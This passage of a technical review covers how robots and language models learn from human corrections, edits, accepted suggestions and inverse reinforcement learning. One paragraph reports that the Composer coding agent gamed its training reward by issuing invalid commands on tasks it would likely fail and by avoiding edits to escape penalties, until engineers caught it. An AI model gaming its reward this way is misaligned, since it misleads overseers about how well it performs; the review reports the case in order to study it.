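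| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability. Throughput for box assembly fell after the first round, then doubled by the end of the second. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

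Amin and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without corrections on the same task and otherwise similar data, so their results do not isolate the effect of the corrections. The T-shirt result shows that a robot can become faster through its own practice alone. The 429 corrected attempts may have contributed a lot or a little to the espresso result.

A fifth experiment does not help here, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it used corrections. The robot had to fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a position that usually led it to fold the shirt wrongly. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learnt this without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

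Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone. They do not expect operators' corrections to improve subtler qualities, such as speed. On the T-shirt task, the robot came close to the speed of the person who gave the demonstrations and became hard to correct at all.

### Which parts of a correction to trust

An operator who takes over a robot arm has to move all of its joints, including those that were already moving correctly. Some parts of her movement therefore matter much more than others. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the important parts by measuring how consistent the corrections are.

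BEE keeps the original robot model fixed and trains a small policy to adjust its proposed movements. A separate correction model predicts how a human would change each proposal. For every dimension $j$ of the movement, such as the angle of one joint, it gives an expected corrected value $\hat a_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. The small policy may choose whatever action $a$ promises the most reward and stays fairly close to the original proposal, as long as

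$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(a_j - \hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\epsilon$ is a fixed limit. Dividing by the spread makes the constraint tight where people correct consistently and loose where they vary. If one joint has a spread of 0.1 and another has a spread of 0.3, a deviation of the same size counts nine times as much for the first. Zhao and colleagues found about this threefold range among the seven joints of an arm plugging in a phone charger.

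They compared BEE with RL Token (RLT), a method that trains on the same kind of corrections but treats them as actions to reproduce. The table gives each method's success rate after training and, in brackets, the share of control steps that the human took over during training:

| Task | Before | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% (22.5%) | 100.0% (12.2%) |
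| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% (62.1%) | 85.0% (17.0%) |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% (85.3%) | 90.0% (65.3%) |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% (26.2%) | 90.0% (27.4%) |

DAgger also lowered the phone-charging robot's success rate, from 90.0% to 63.3%. Imitating corrections wholesale can evidently do harm, at least with only 90 episodes. With about three times the data, RLT reached 96.7% on the same task. When Zhao and colleagues removed the separate weighting of dimensions from BEE, it still did well on the charger but fell far behind on the snack packet.

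Each success rate comes from 60 trials, and Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version of RLT because no public one existed. The reasoning behind BEE also has a gap, because consistent behavior can be wrong. An operator with a bad habit will repeat it every time, and the constraint will then hold the robot tightly to that habit. Zhao and colleagues leave the case of several operators, who might have different habits, to future work.

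The Meituan team use the criticism in a correction more directly. In their procedure, called Rollback, the operator pauses the robot near a failure, returns it to an earlier position and shows a better continuation. This produces a bad and a good continuation from the same starting point. Their training method, CFG-DAgger, uses the robot's continuation as a negative example and the human's as a positive one, without a value function.

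This method inserted an Ethernet cable successfully in 70% of 30 trials, more often than human-gated DAgger or RECAP did with the same data. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. The comparison also used a modified version of RECAP that left failed attempts out of the policy's training, because the team had found that this worked better.

### Learning the reason for a correction

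The methods so far change what the robot does in situations like the corrected one, but people usually correct a robot for a reason that applies more widely. If someone pushes a robot's arm down because it is carrying a cup too high, she probably wants it to carry cups lower from then on. A conventional controller gives way while she pushes and then returns to its planned path, so she has to push again.

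Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence about the robot's objective. Suppose the reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as the cup's height and tilt, with weights $\theta$. The push bends the planned path into a new path $\xi'$, and the robot updates the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi') - \Phi(\xi)\big),$$

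where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. If the push lowers the cup's average height from 0.5 to 0.3 metres and $\alpha$ is 2, the weight on height falls by 0.4. The robot then plans the rest of its path again with the new weights and carries the cup lower without further pushing. In a user study, people needed less effort to correct a robot that learnt in this way than one that only gave way.

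However, someone pressing the arm down may tilt the cup by accident, and the robot would then learn that she likes tilted cups. Bajcsy and colleagues' follow-up, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), assumes that each push concerns a single feature and updates only that one. With either method, someone has to list the features beforehand, and the robot cannot learn a reason that isn't on the list.

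Words can help identify the reason for a correction. In Bahety, Peri and colleagues' *OopsieRecover* (2026), the operator takes over and also states the correction's purpose, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". This clarifies which property mattered, but the robot still needs the movement because the sentence doesn't specify how much tilt is too much.

A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, uses the two to write a short program. One part, the gate, determines when the correction applies, and another measures how badly the robot is violating it. The system checks that the program gives worse scores to the robot's movements just before the takeover than to the human's movements after it. If the check fails, the vision-language model revises the program. Later, the robot considers several possible movements and picks the one the program scores best.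 The original robot model does not change.

On three real tasks, robots given three to six corrections per task completed 61.0% of the stages on average, against 35.1% for the next-best method. On a simulated coffee-making task, OopsieRecover reached 84% success with eight corrections, while human-gated DAgger reached 28% with at least as many (the paper gives the number inconsistently). Bahety and colleagues also tested a program learnt from a single correction about not hitting the steam handle. They drove the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and it avoided the collision every time.

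The simulated results overstate how well the method works, because the robot could use the simulator's own physics to predict the outcome of each movement. The programs can also describe only spatial relations, so they would not capture how hard to press. The operator also has to know why she intervened. This is easier than describing a whole skill from memory, since the mistake is in front of her and she has to explain only one decision. But people can misreport their reasons even for a decision they have just made. Checking the program against her movements guards against some of these errors, but it would not catch a mistaken reason that fitted the movements just as well.

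Sometimes a robot needs only a reminder of the next step. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoachSI* that robot models often stall partway through long kitchen tasks although they can do each step separately. Naming the next step made a stalled model 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, while naming the wrong one lowered its chance of finishing the task. A vision-language model chose the reminders from a prepared list of steps. After one model was trained on the attempts in which it had succeeded with reminders, its success rate without them rose from 47.4% to as much as 59.3%. Extra human demonstrations raised it only to 49.4%. The reminders did not explain how to move, so they would not help a robot that lacked the skill.

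### What supervision costs

Corrections take more of an expert's time than the length of the corrected segments suggests. In the phone-charging task, the human controlled the robot for only 12.2% of the steps but had to watch the rest to know when to take over. Two other methods in Zhao and colleagues' comparison trained policies from scratch. With these methods, the human was in control more than 90% of the time, and neither policy ever succeeded on its own.

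Interventions also tend to come late. A person needs about a second to react, and in that time the robot in the RECAP experiments carries out 50 commands. Some mistakes cause no visible trouble until much later. An operator who takes over when the filter holder won't go into the espresso machine can show the robot how to recover from a bad grip, but not how to grip the holder properly in the first place. Going back to an earlier position, as in Rollback, solves this only if the scene can be restored, which it can't be after the robot has spilt the coffee.

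The record is hardest to interpret when the expert does nothing. She may approve of the machine's action, think it clumsy but not worth interrupting, or have looked away, and the record looks the same in each case. Suppose 10% of a machine's actions are bad, and the expert, when she is watching, stops 90% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. If she always watches, about 1.1% of the actions she lets pass are bad. The share rises to 5.8% if she looks away half the time, and to 10% if she never watches.

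Human-gated DAgger avoids the problem by ignoring the machine's uncorrected actions, but this also discards any approval the expert implied by not intervening. RECAP evaluates those actions with its value function. OopsieRecover assumes that the robot was already going wrong just before a takeover. It sets its alarm threshold to the lowest level of violation found in those moments while the gate is active, so the alarm may later go off for behaviour that the operator was still content to watch. None of these methods records whether the expert was paying attention.

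## Can a machine learn from the edits an expert makes to its drafts?

A doctor has to check a machine-written note before she signs it, and a programmer has to fix suggested code before it will run. They make these edits anyway, so nobody has to pay them to produce training data. They also know what the text is for, which a hired rater comparing two drafts may not. And they can take their time, unlike an operator who has to correct a robot arm while it is moving.

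An edit shows what the expert changed but not why, and the methods below differ mainly in what they assume about the reason.

### One edit, three signals

Suppose a machine drafts two sentences for the note that a patient takes home from hospital:

> The patient has pneumonia. Continue antibiotics and return if symptoms get worse.

The doctor changes them to:

> The patient has pneumonia. Continue amoxicillin for five days and return if symptoms get worse.

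Let $x$ be the information the machine had, $y$ its draft and $y'$ the edited version. The simplest way to use the edit is to treat $y'$ as a model answer and minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$. Eleven of the 15 words in $y'$ were already in the draft, so most of the training concerns words the doctor left alone.

The two versions also form a preference, since the doctor presumably thinks hers is better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training, the loss is

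$$L_{\text{pair}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_0(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right).$$

The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.12 if training makes the edited version four times as probable as before and the draft half as probable.

Finally, the amount of editing can serve as a penalty in training. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Here the doctor substituted one word and inserted three, so the distance is 4, or 0.33 per word of the draft. A second model can learn to predict this penalty, and reinforcement learning can then make drafts with low penalties more probable.

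Each signal can mislead. If the doctor was in a hurry, she may have left in "if symptoms get worse" even though she would have preferred a list of warning signs. Training on her text then teaches the model to write the vague ending, and the edit cost of 4 understates what was wrong with the draft. The preference is more reliable, because her version is still better than the draft.

Other edits are a matter of taste. A colleague who likes bullet points might rearrange the whole note, which would count as many edits even though the draft contained no mistake. Changing "five" days to "seven" counts as only one edit and could matter far more. If the doctor later changes her mind about bullet points, her old and new edits will form contradictory preferences.

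The most serious problem arises when the reason for an edit lies outside the text. Suppose nothing in $x$ mentions amoxicillin, and the doctor knew about it only because she had just prescribed it. The draft was right to be vague, but training on the edited text teaches the machine to name a drug without evidence, the preference rewards the same invention, and the cost penalises the vague wording.

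### Putting the reason into words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model guess the reason for each edit. Their method, CIPHER, changes the model's prompt and leaves its weights alone:

1. Find the most similar earlier tasks and the preferences inferred from them.
2. Combine these into one description, and write the new draft with it in the prompt.
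3. If the user changes the draft substantially, ask the language model what preference would explain the changes.
4. Store that description for later use.

In the test, the system summarised documents from five sources and wrote emails from four kinds of notes. GPT-4 played a user with a hidden preference for each source, and edited any draft that did not fit. For film reviews the preference was "question answering style, direct, concise", and for news articles it was a playful story for young children. The system received 200 documents in mixed order and was never told which source a document came from.

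| Method | Total editing, summaries (tokens) | Total editing, emails (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from the first rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same, with the model asked to infer a preference first | 40,747 | 24,292 |
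| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference given | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 32% for summaries and 68% for emails, and a version with a different measure of similarity reduced it by 73% for emails. Inferring a single preference for all summaries led to more editing than learning nothing, probably because a style that suits one source is wrong for the others. Even with CIPHER, summaries needed five times as much editing as when the model had the true preference. The preference CIPHER inferred was closest to the right one in 48% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing.

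Seven people also compared CIPHER's summaries with those from the method that put past edits in the prompt. In 11 of the 15 pairs, a majority preferred CIPHER's summary.

As with a rubric, a user can read a description such as "bullet points, brief" and correct it. But the method can store only preferences that fit in a short description, and the model's explanation of an edit is a guess, like the steps that GPT-4o inferred from tutors' transcripts.

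### Combining the signals

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) returned to the three signals and asked when each works best. In their setup, the learner first trains on a large log of past drafts and edits (the offline stage). It then writes a smaller number of drafts for users and tries to keep the total editing low (the online stage).

They define the best policy $\pi^*$ as the one that minimises

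$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big),$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the expected cost of editing draft $y$, and the second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. On this definition, a mistake that users never notice costs nothing.

The analysis of the first two signals needs an assumption about how people edit. If $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the chance that a user turns $y$ into $y'$, then

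$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

So if the best policy is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users must be three times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as $y'$ into $y$. Misra and colleagues also assume that a user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best answer in a single edit.

One round of editing therefore shrinks the gap between the drafts and the best policy to at most $1-\gamma$ of its original size. At most a tenth of the gap remains if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but up to nine-tenths may remain if it is 0.1. A policy trained on the edited texts has the same remaining gap, and collecting more edits of the same kind does not remove it.

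DPO avoids this problem because it only requires an edit to improve the draft. However, the drafts must vary enough to distinguish good policies from bad ones, and DPO can need a very large number of examples if the policy is allowed to move far from the starting model. Learning from the cost works well when the cost is easy to predict and the starting model already produces good answers reasonably often. Misra and colleagues analysed a cautious version of this method but left it out of their experiments because it was hard to implement.

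They combined the other two signals in two ways. "Early" ensembling trains one policy on a weighted sum of the edited-text and preference objectives. "Late" ensembling first trains a policy on the edited texts, another on the preferences and a third on both. During the online stage, it then chooses the policy with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $C$ is the policy's total editing cost so far, $N$ is how often the system has used it, $t$ is the current round and $\alpha$ sets how much to explore. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, one policy has averaged 0.40 over 100 drafts, and another has averaged 0.45 over four. Their values are about 0.38 and 0.34, so the system tries the second again, since four drafts are too few to rule it out.

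The experiments used Gao and colleagues' two tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the drafts and another language model, Qwen 3 32B, playing the user. A "strong" user edited for every part of the hidden preference, while a "weak" user picked some parts at random and ignored the rest. The logs contained 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from each kind of user. The online stage always used the strong user and lasted 200 rounds. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to the length of the draft:

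| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

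The summarization results fit the theory well. Training on edited texts helped a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. With the weak user, DPO did better on both tasks. DPO may have done poorly with the strong user simply because the policies it trained tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetitions, but only after 200 characters.

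Combining the signals helped a lot with summaries but little or not at all with emails, where DPO alone was at least as good. Late ensembling was never far behind the best method in the table, but the two ensembles were nearly tied on Misra and colleagues' measure of the worst shortfall, at about 0.16 each. The main patterns held when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the online stage.

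Neither paper used human edits for training. In Gao and colleagues' study, three people edited some finished summaries, but the researchers told them which preference to apply. These experiments therefore test whether a system can recover a preference already written down in a phrase, and provide no evidence about judgements that an expert cannot state. A simulated user also has no patients and no knowledge from outside the conversation, so its edits do not address the problem with the amoxicillin.

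### When clinicians know more than the model

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) found in *Actionable Feedback* that this problem is common. They analysed clinicians' edits to 30,000 notes that an AI product had drafted from their conversations with patients. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's input did not support.

Because these notes are private, Jeong and colleagues built a substitute data set from the records of 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small open models drafted summaries of each stay, and GPT-5.5 simulated the editing by revising the drafts to match the summaries that doctors had originally written.

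Training on the revised drafts made the models' summaries more like the doctors' but less faithful to the records. Qwen-2.5-7B's score for matching the doctors' clinical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label each edit and undo the unsupported ones before training. With the filtered edits, the models generally still got better at matching the doctors' terms and largely kept their accuracy.

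Nurse practitioners checked the summaries for ten admissions. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. In nine, the model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model.

Filtering discards what the doctor noticed while examining the patient or learnt from a colleague, which is a drawback for anyone trying to capture expertise. The model learns to leave such details out. To learn to notice them itself, it would need a record of what the doctor saw and heard.

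Edits that reflect personal taste are harder to filter out. GPT-5.5's labels for whether an edit was personal matched the nurses' majority view in only 13 of 25 cases, and the nurses all agreed in only 16. For two of the three models, also removing the edits labeled personal reduced the gains in matching the doctors' summaries, so some of those edits probably contained useful information.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

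Programming tools receive a simpler signal many times a day, when a developer accepts or ignores a suggestion. The code editor Cursor trains its Tab feature on this signal. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with an example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

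$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it pays to make the suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but it works on the same principle.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and most of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones. Answer querying doesn't teach a model when to withhold a suggestion, so the signal is valuable even though it contains no explanation.

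However, a rejection does not always mean that the suggestion was bad. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source set-up that records a rejection if the developer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. A developer who spent longer than that considering a good suggestion would count as rejecting it.

Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after training, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Composer also learnt to exploit gaps in the reward. Training originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learnt to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of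 making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers caught both problems and changed the training. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when training uses real users than when it uses a simulated test. That seems right for failures that users notice, but a hidden bug can stay in the code for months and count as a success.

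Other tools learn from the code that developers end up with. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained Tencent's code-completion model on the code that developers eventually left where they had been typing. A language model trimmed this code to the part that would have been useful when the suggestion was made. Over five months of refining the process, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had not just learnt one company's habits. But *Echo* acknowledges that the code a developer leaves may be a temporary "compromise", and accepting a suggestion does not show that the suggested code was good.

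GitHub had less success with finished code. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a first attempt that used pull requests, which are completed sets of changes submitted for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and performed worse than a model with no special training. Pull requests omit the order of the changes, the abandoned attempts and nearly all the moments when the right action was to do nothing. GitHub got better results after recording volunteers as they edited. Echo also trains on an end result, but it links each piece of code to the moment when the developer needed it, which may explain why it worked better.

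All of these tools learn from large numbers of developers, expert or not. The technology publication Every has tried to capture the judgement of one person, its editor in chief, Kate Lee. Prompts and style guides could convey the rules she could state, but not how she chose between them when they conflicted. *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) describes how Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, therefore trained several models on 30,027 of her past suggestions. He wanted a model that would suggest nine out of ten of the edits she would make and make no serious errors. He also wanted nine out of ten of its suggestions to be acceptable to her unchanged. The article gave no results. *The Case for Cloning Your Coworkers* (2026) reports that by August, Every's writers were using a different tool, a set of instructions for GPT-5.6 based on Lee's past edits. Lee accepts, modifies or rejects the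 tool's suggestions, and OpenAI's Codex rewrites the instructions in response.

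## Can the goal behind a skill be recovered from what the expert does?

A tool built from an editor's past changes can repeat them in similar drafts, but a new kind of article may need changes she has never made. The autopilots of 1992, whose rules did not represent the pilots' goals, had the same limitation. A machine that represented the expert's goal could work out what to do in situations the expert had never met.

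A goal can also be much simpler to describe than the behaviour it produces. A taxi driver who knows Pittsburgh can decide which way to go at every junction on the way to any address. Her preferences might be described by a few numbers, such as how many extra seconds she would drive to avoid a hard turn. Those preferences may still apply in another city, where her decisions about Pittsburgh's junctions would be useless.

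### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed an expert who always acts optimally and described all the reward functions that would make her behaviour optimal.

Suppose a driver turns right at a junction. Her route takes ten minutes and has one hard turn, while the route to the left would take eight minutes and have four. If she is minimising a weighted sum of minutes and hard turns, with weights $w_m$ and $w_h$, her choice implies

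$$10w_m + w_h \le 8w_m + 4w_h, \quad\text{so}\quad w_h \ge \tfrac{2}{3}w_m.$$

A hard turn must therefore bother her at least as much as 40 seconds of driving. Each further choice adds another inequality and narrows the possible weights. However, setting both weights to zero satisfies every inequality, because it makes all routes equally good. Real drivers also make mistakes, and after one careless turn there may be no sensible weights that fit all of their choices.

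Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by making good routes probable instead of certain. If $f_\zeta$ lists the features of route $\zeta$ and $\theta$ their weights, the probability that a driver takes the route is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}}.$$

In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and a route whose reward is one point higher is 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the drivers' own routes. The method uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further preference for any route.

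Training adjusts the weights until the model's averages match the drivers'. If the drivers average two hard turns per trip and the model predicts three, training lowers the weight on hard turns.

If the expert's true reward is any weighted sum of the features, two policies with the same average features earn the same average reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) relies on this. A machine that matches the expert's averages can therefore do about as well as she does without recovering her reward, at least in the environment where it learnt.

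Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers, whose satellite-navigation records covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They trained the model on about 1,850 trips and tested it on 7,403 others, giving it only the start and the destination:

| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% predicted correctly |
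|---|---|---|
| Assume that drivers take the fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning, an earlier method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Model each turn as a separate choice | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

One set of weights worked for all destinations, so the preferences carried over to new trips. But the weights improved on the assumption that drivers take the fastest route by only about six percentage points, and nobody tested them in a second city.

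### Every act of teaching as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this idea to other kinds of teaching. On their account, an expert who demonstrates, corrects or compares is always choosing one option $c$ from a choice set $\mathcal{C}$, the options the learner assumes she was choosing among. Each option implies some behaviour by the machine, $\psi(c)$. If the expert's reward function is $r$, she chooses $c$ with probability

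$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best option. When it is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always chooses the best. With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, and when the options are all the possible routes it becomes Ziebart and colleagues' model.

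| What the expert does | Options the learner assumes she had | Behaviour that each option implies |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two outputs | The two outputs | The output itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | The demonstration itself |
| Corrects a robot by pushing it | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to include the push |
| Switches the machine off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying where it is or carrying on as planned |

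People can reveal their goals without trying to teach. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot can infer that it should too.

### What else could she have done?

The choice set affects the answer more than one might expect. Suppose a robot car can take route A, B or C. The routes earn 2, 1 and 0 points if the expert's goal is speed, and 0, 1 and 2 if it is safety. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two goals, and $\beta$ is 1.

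If the expert demonstrates route C, the formula gives that choice a probability of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^0+e^1+e^2} \approx 0.67$$

when her goal is safety, and $e^0$ divided by the same total, or 0.09, when it is speed. The robot's belief in safety rises to $0.67/(0.67+0.09)$, or 88%.

Now suppose that the robot sets off on route A and the expert nudges it onto B. The robot has to assume something about what else she could have done:

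| What the expert does | Options assumed | Probability if the goal is speed | Probability if the goal is safety | Resulting belief in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates C | A, B, C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 88% |
| Nudges the robot from A to B | A, B | 0.27 | 0.73 | 73% |
| Nudges the robot from A to B | A, B, C | 0.24 | 0.24 | 50% |

Suppose an expert nudges a robot to B. If A and B were the only options, she gave up speed for safety. If she could also have nudged it to C, the same movement is equally likely under either goal, and the robot learns nothing from it.

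Engineers have assumed either that a person chose from all possible pushes or that they chose between two options. Jeon and colleagues call the first a correction and the second an improvement. They warn that when the set of options is unstated, a learner can assume the wrong set and so infer the wrong reward. If a learner assumes that a hurried doctor chose her edited note from all possible notes, it will treat every sentence she left alone as the best available.

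Small modelling decisions also change the options the expert is assumed to choose from. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them share their first road. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that treats each turn as a separate choice gives the route with its own first road a probability of one half and the others a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues also restricted the options to a set of reasonably good routes to save computing time, so their model could not learn from the fact that drivers avoided terrible ones.

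A learner can infer an unstated norm from what experts avoid, but only if it knows which moves they are leaving out. Collins's martial artist never uses a baseball bat. If the learner counts the bat among his options, every bout is evidence that he cares about more than winning. If it assumes he was choosing only among kicks and throws, a reward for winning alone fits his behaviour just as well.

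### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with the right choice set and unlimited data, several reward functions can fit an expert's behaviour equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the reward partially identifiable in such cases.

The best-known source of this ambiguity is reward shaping. Suppose a courier earns 10 points for reaching an address. A second reward function keeps those 10 points, adds 1 point for each street she moves closer to the address, and subtracts 1 point for each street she moves further away. If she starts five streets away, every route to the address earns exactly 5 extra points, however much it winds. The best route is the same under both rewards, so an observer can't tell which one she has, however many deliveries they watch.

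In general, let $U(s)$ be any function of the situation that is zero where the task ends, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The reward

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma U(s') - U(s)$$

for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ has the same best behaviour as $r$. (In the courier's case, $U$ is minus the distance to the address and $\gamma$ is 1.) Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other kind of change can alter the best behaviour in some environment.

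Shaping does little harm by itself. It preserves the best behaviour in every environment, so a machine that plans perfectly will do the same thing with the original reward or the shaped one, even in a new city.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a more damaging ambiguity, which arises when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a shortcut is icy half the time. One driver loses 10 points on an icy road and gains 10 on a clear one, while another gets zero either way. The shortcut is worth zero on average to both, so they use it equally often. In a city where the shortcut is always icy, the first driver would lose 10 points by taking it, while the second would still get zero. A machine that had learnt the second driver's reward from watching the first would send the first driver down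 the shortcut there, despite the loss.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one. Then, for any average value you choose, there is a reward function that fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires a reward that can vary with an action's result, so it does not hold for simpler kinds of reward function. But many real goals do depend on the results of actions.

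This ambiguity seldom matters if the machine stays in the environment where the expert worked. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that many projects could safely ignore it because all the rewards that fitted their data served their purpose equally well. The ambiguity caused problems when researchers transferred a learnt reward to a new environment, and such transfer is the main reason for learning the reward instead of copying the expert's actions.

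### Is it a goal or a bad habit?

So far the learner has known roughly how the expert turns her goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined the case where the learner lacks this knowledge. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns a reward into actions. The planner includes the expert's biases and mistakes as well as her skill.

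Suppose a tutor often gives away the answer. Several explanations fit everything she does:

- She wants pupils to finish quickly, and she acts on that goal competently.
- She wants pupils to finish slowly, and she always does the opposite of what would achieve her goal.
- She wants nothing at all, and her behaviour is pure routine.
- She wants pupils to learn, and she has a bad habit.

A rational agent with reward $r$ and an anti-rational agent with reward $-r$ behave identically in every situation, so watching them in more situations won't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

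Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program that already contains the behaviour needs hardly any more code to add that the expert wants nothing. The mirror-image explanation is about as short as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. The explanation most people would find sensible is longer because it has to describe a person's particular biases.

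We reject the anti-rational tutor using knowledge about people that isn't in the recordings. A machine learning from those recordings needs some of that knowledge too. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a normative assumption.

The usual assumption that experts are right apart from random errors accounts for occasional slips but not for habits. Suppose the tutor gives away the answer 60% of the time and offers a hint the other 40%. With $\beta$ at 1, the choice formula implies that she values giving away the answer more than giving a hint by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. If this is a bad habit, the machine will learn it as a goal and may pursue it more consistently than she does. Behaviour cloning would also have copied the habit, but a machine that has learned it as a goal can find new ways to give answers away.

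### When the goal is not on the list

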